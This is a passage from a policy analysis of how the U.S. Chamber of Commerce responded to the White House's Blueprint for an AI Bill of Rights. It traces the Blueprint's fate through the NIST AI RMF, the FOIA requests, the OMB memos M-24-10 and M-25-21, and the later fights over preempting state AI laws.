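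An AI regulation expert who spoke anonymously to FedScoop said the Blueprint fails to distinguish between companies that create AI systems and companies that use them. OSTP does often address "designers, developers, and deployers" together. If a vendor sells a hiring tool to an employer, it isn't always clear which of them should explain a rejection or pay for an outside evaluation. NIST handles this better. It describes the tasks of different groups and warns that an organisation using a ready-made model may not recognise risks specific to its own use. NIST's framework doesn't settle who would be liable either, but it gives the two companies a better starting point for dividing the work.

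### How far the preference for voluntary rules went

In March 2023 the Chamber seemed to move towards regulation. Its AI Commission, led by former congressmen John Delaney and Mike Ferguson, had heard from 87 witnesses at five field hearings. Some criticized how companies used AI. Crenshaw's testimony quotes Doug Bloch, a Teamsters union official, who worried more about algorithms supervising his members, a concern OSTP shared, than about robots taking their jobs.

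The commission's report called for a "risk-based regulatory framework". Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* described this as a departure from the Chamber's usual opposition to regulation. But the report rejected a single set of rules for every industry in favour of "flexible, industry-specific guidance and best practices", and most people don't consider guidance to be regulation.

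In July 2023, when OSTP asked the public about national priorities for AI, C_TEC told it that the commission's report had advocated a "gap-filling" approach based on existing laws, in which the government would add rules only where current law falls short (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). The Chamber called the commission independent, but it used the report in its own lobbying, submitting it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that December (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023).

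In its second question that July, OSTP asked how to use the practices in both the Blueprint and the AI RMF to address harms from systems such as large language models. C_TEC discussed only the AI RMF in its answer. It asked for more investment in NIST's framework and for profiles covering generative AI, and argued that flexible, voluntary approaches would stay ahead of regulations that might quickly become outdated.

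OSTP also asked what else was needed to reduce algorithmic discrimination, and gave hiring as one example. C_TEC recommended federal research, science education, access to government data, shared computing power and open-source tools. Crenshaw had given Congress the same five recommendations, in much the same words, ten months earlier. Better data and research could well make hiring tools fairer, but C_TEC didn't propose requiring anyone to test a hiring tool before using it or to tell applicants about it.

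### The AI RMF in late 2026

The Chamber got the generative AI profile it had asked for. NIST released the profile on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The framework is still voluntary, as the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) confirms.

The framework's name no longer quite matches federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST has retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework there under its original name.

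The contents of NIST's framework may change more. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) listed this among its Action Plan tasks in a March briefing, and it has posted a notice above its *Executive Summary* that a revised version is in progress. NIST had planned to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, by 2028.

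The Chamber had praised the AI RMF as the product of a long, open process, but this time the White House decided some of the changes before that review took place. The effect on the maker of a hiring tool depends on what NIST does with its material on fairness. NIST could delete a passage about diversity in a company's workforce and keep the advice on testing for bias. If it cut that advice too, the maker would still have to obey civil rights law, but would have less federal guidance on how to check whether its tool violated that law.

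## What did the Chamber do next, and what became of the Blueprint?

On 9 February 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) sent six agencies requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. The requests went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the FTC, the Departments of Education and of Health and Human Services, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The Chamber said it wanted details about the lack of transparency and "adequate stakeholder involvement" in the Blueprint's development.

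### The records requests

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2023), Crenshaw asked the FTC for all its communications with OSTP about the Blueprint since 23 November 2020, when the presidential transition began. The request covered text messages, calendar entries and "encrypted or self-destructing messages". He also asked the FTC to expedite the request and waive its fees, arguing that the public needed the records to judge the White House's "largely unspecified" claims of extensive consultation.

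According to Bloomberg Law, the Chamber wanted to know who had helped write the Blueprint and which businesses they had dealt with. Messages between two government offices were an odd place to look for that. OSTP had held the meetings with businesses, but the Chamber didn't send OSTP a request in February. Correspondence with the FTC was more likely to show whether a regulator planned to use the Blueprint, which Crenshaw also wanted to know.

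Crenshaw described the Blueprint to the FTC as a "recently announced White House policy", and the Chamber used the same words in its *HHS AI FOIA Request*. However, the Blueprint's disclaimer says the document isn't government policy. Crenshaw also mentioned companies "attempting to comply with the Blueprint", although compliance was voluntary.

On 17 August the Chamber sent two more requests, one to OSTP and one to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying. In a statement that day, reproduced by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), Quaadman complained that agencies implementing the Blueprint "as policy" would put American companies at a disadvantage. He pointed out that the administration had called it a white paper, not a policy. Yet in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2023) to OSTP that same day, Crenshaw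 again called it a "White House policy".

The two positions are compatible if the Chamber meant that agencies were treating a white paper as policy. Quaadman didn't name such an agency, but the new requests could have revealed one. Crenshaw asked for OSTP's communications with GSA and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to find out whether the Blueprint was affecting procurement.

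Quaadman also said that none of the first six requests had been "adequately addressed". In February Crenshaw had cited a legal deadline of 20 business days, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and even the longer period had ended in March. Quaadman didn't say whether the agencies had refused, sent too little or not answered. The Chamber had promised to publish what it received, but its February page has only the six requests, and in August it posted only the two new ones (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). The campaign has therefore added nothing to the public record about who wrote the Blueprint.

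### What agencies did in the first year

*Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024), a Virginia Commonwealth University study, used public records to look for the Blueprint's influence on 15 federal departments. It found that only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work that matched at least one of its principles, but there was little sign that the Blueprint was the reason.

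Much of that work had started earlier. The Department of Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a guide to trustworthy AI that September. Treasury appointed an official responsible for AI two months after the Blueprint came out, but did so to comply with an executive order President Trump had signed in 2020. Lage and colleagues thought that such orders, and public concern after the release of ChatGPT, probably mattered more than the Blueprint. They judged its impact across the departments to be "limited to non-existent".

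This makes the Chamber's alarm in early 2023 look premature, but the study could easily have missed some influence, because an official who borrows an idea from a white paper has no reason to acknowledge it in a public document. Lage and colleagues also didn't systematically review independent agencies such as the CFPB, EEOC and FTC, which made up half of the Chamber's original list.

### The campaign to make it binding

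Civil society groups, by contrast, wanted the Blueprint to have the legal force it lacked. On 3 August 2023, nine of them, including the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Biden, who was preparing an executive order on AI. In the letter, published by the Center for American Progress (2023), they asked him to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, contractors and recipients of federal grants. They proposed that agencies submit plans within 90 days, comply fully within a year and stop using any system that did not comply. The groups wanted no exemption for law enforcement or national security, although OSTP had made allowances for both.

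They reasoned that the government could change the market by changing what it bought. They wrote that agencies should assess their AI tools under NIST's framework, the Chamber's preferred alternative, and publish summaries, but that doing so was "not a substitute" for binding rules based on rights. They also praised OSTP's year of "extensive stakeholder engagement", including with industry, whereas the Chamber saw the process as closed.

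More than 60 organisations were making the same demand by September, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023). Members of Congress followed with their own letter, which Senator Markey's office published.

The Chamber told Axios that such requirements would be too burdensome and hard to enforce without guidance on how to implement them. Crenshaw said they would not help American competitiveness and would be in "stark contrast" to the White House's statement at the launch that the Blueprint was non-binding.

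The groups had already answered the point about guidance, since they wanted OMB to write detailed instructions for each principle. Crenshaw was right about the launch, but a president can adopt a white paper's recommendations later, and OSTP had invited policymakers to do that. His objection was a stronger argument for the new round of consultation he also requested, because companies had never had a chance to comment on the Blueprint's text as a set of rules.

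### From white paper to binding rules

The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, drew on the Blueprint but did not adopt it wholesale. It required OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework. These included public consultation, checks on data quality, action against algorithmic discrimination, notice that AI was in use, monitoring, and human consideration of adverse decisions. The order left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum.

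The Chamber was fairly positive about Biden's order. Its staff attended the signing, and *Future of AI* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023) welcomed several priorities that the Chamber's own AI commission had recommended. In a statement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023), Quaadman called the order a step towards a risk-based framework, but he objected to its short, overlapping deadlines and warned the FTC and CFPB not to treat it as "a license to do as they please". He didn't mention the Blueprint, although Biden had cited it by name and instructed OMB to draw on it.

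OMB released its draft memo two days later. The OMB (2023) notice gave the public until 5 December to comment, about a month from its formal publication. The Chamber and other associations asked for more time, but OMB refused. Companies were also answering other federal requests, so the deadline was a real constraint, though this time they had a draft to criticise.

In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) repeated several of its complaints about the Blueprint without naming it. It said that the definition of "rights-impacting" AI could cover low-risk uses, and that there were still no technical or professional standards for auditing algorithms. It wanted OMB to follow NIST's framework and use the OECD's definitions where possible. It also doubted that agencies could keep publishing annual lists of all their uses of AI, and thought the lists should cover only high-risk ones. But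 OMB had limited freedom to narrow the lists, because Congress had already required agencies to compile them.

OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared it with the Blueprint in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. They found that both documents list the same three areas of concern (civil rights, equal opportunity, and access to important services) in closely matching language, and that some sentences about testing are nearly identical. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she isn't a neutral judge of their importance, but the paper prints the testing passages side by side so readers can compare them.

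Unlike the Blueprint, M-24-10 required an agency to stop using a system if it couldn't meet the minimum practices by 1 December 2024, unless it had a waiver or an extension. OMB also set a clearer test for which systems were covered. The Blueprint covers systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, while M-24-10 covered AI whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision. Software that only suggests which benefit claims a caseworker should open first might meet the Blueprint's test and fail OMB's. But OMB rejected the idea that a system could be too simple to count as AI, so a basic statistical model that decided who got benefits would still be covered.

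The rules reached companies through procurement, as the Chamber had feared. In September 2024 OMB told agencies to make sure the AI they bought met the new requirements. The rules didn't affect a bank's own lending model, but an agency buying benefits software now needed evidence of testing from the company selling it.

Agencies complied unevenly. Friedler and Selbst found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported 145 uses of AI that affected safety or rights and obtained extensions for almost all of them. It described in detail the dangers of the systems it did assess, such as a model that predicts suicide risk among veterans. The Justice Department reported 140 such uses and took no extensions, but it wrote "None" every time it had to list the key risks of a system already in operation. Those systems included ShotSpotter, which is meant to detect gunfire and is known for false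 alarms.

### What the Trump administration kept

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, along with the 2021 order on racial equity that the Blueprint's foreword cites. On 23 January he gave OMB 60 days to revise its memo and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order (White House, 2025). The Blueprint came out a year before that order, so the review didn't cover it, and as a white paper it had no legal force to remove.

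On 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the agency promised to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". The new memo was about a third shorter, but the old structure survived. Agencies still had to test important systems, assess their effects, monitor them, and stop using any that didn't comply. The cuts fell mostly on the protections that individuals could use themselves:

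| Protection | Blueprint, 2022 | M-24-10, 2024 | M-25-21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Action on bias | Recommended, including for unintended gaps | Required for unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Limited to possible breaches of existing law |
| Telling people when AI has counted against them | Recommended | Required | Dropped |
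| A way to opt out | Recommended where appropriate | Required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeals | Recommended | Required | Kept |

Friedler and Selbst were more struck by how much had survived than by the cuts. They attribute the continuity partly to agencies needing instructions to apply broad principles, and partly to laws and a first-term Trump order that were still in force. But they think OMB meant to weaken the protections against discrimination, because it removed all mention of "equity" and "bias". Under a companion memo on procurement, companies selling high-impact AI to the government still had to help agencies comply.

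### The Chamber's new requests

In October 2025 the Chamber wrote to OSTP again, after the office asked which regulations were holding AI back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists older federal documents that the Chamber wanted OSTP to review, but the Blueprint isn't among them. The Chamber thought the government should revise or formally withdraw some of the listed documents.

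The Chamber had recommended NIST's voluntary framework instead of the Blueprint. In 2025 it asked for the framework to be revised to match Trump's AI Action Plan, and complained that state legislation increasingly cited it as "a de facto regulatory baseline". The Chamber had the same worry in 2022, when it feared that policymakers would turn the Blueprint's voluntary advice into law.

It also asked for a major change in how the law treats discrimination by AI. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even unintentionally. The Chamber wanted to require claimants to show intent and that the model had used information about the protected trait. It argued that gaps between groups can arise from harmless statistical noise, and that liability for them would discourage companies from building accurate models.

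Small gaps can arise by chance, but courts and regulators can test for that without requiring proof of intent. Such a requirement would miss cases like the résumé tool described in the Blueprint, which penalised the word "women's". A rejected applicant would have struggled to prove that anyone intended the penalty, and the developer could have argued that the model never received her sex as an input.

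The Chamber also sought relief from a rule requiring lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which the White House had promoted alongside the Blueprint. It said the rule kept lenders from using complex models that are hard to interpret, and proposed a "safe harbor" for lenders that governed those models internally. The safe harbor could widen access to credit if the newer models are more accurate, but a refused borrower might learn less about what to correct.

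### State laws and preemption

The Chamber mainly asked for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except in areas such as insurance where it accepted a state role. It had campaigned on this since at least November 2023, when it and more than 60 state and local chambers published an open letter against a "patchwork" of rules. By October 2025, it had counted more than 1,100 state AI bills introduced that year.

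Two of the measures the Chamber criticised closely resemble parts of the Blueprint. Colorado's SB-205 covered AI in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care, and addressed discriminatory results as well as intent. California's privacy regulator had written rules requiring companies to notify people before using certain automated systems and to let them opt out. The Chamber put the cost of California's rules at half a billion dollars, and cited a think tank's projection that Colorado's law could lead to the loss of up to 40,000 jobs.

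Both states enacted ideas found in the Blueprint, but the resemblance doesn't prove that either borrowed them from OSTP. Transparency, fairness and privacy were already common themes in AI ethics. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of principles in which more than half included all three. They also cite a Maryland statute requiring the state to set rules for its own use of AI, but as an example of the same kind of governance, not as a law derived from the Blueprint.

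In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), Crenshaw praised the order but wanted Congress to make a national policy permanent. A later president could withdraw an executive order as easily as Trump had withdrawn Biden's.

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the suspension would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", and large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The quoted wording might still let a state regulate how an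 employer uses a hiring tool, which is closer to the Blueprint's concerns than model development is.

The question was still open in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a preemption fight that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, while Congress considered a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed.

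Meanwhile, the Chamber also opposed local rules. In October 2026 it submitted testimony on ten AI bills before the New York City Council. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, warned of further fragmentation and asked the council to set clear standards before enforcing anything. Tomkowitz also repeated Crenshaw's first complaint about the Blueprint, that broad definitions could cover routine software. The consequences were more serious this time because the New York package included civil penalties, private lawsuits and possible criminal charges.
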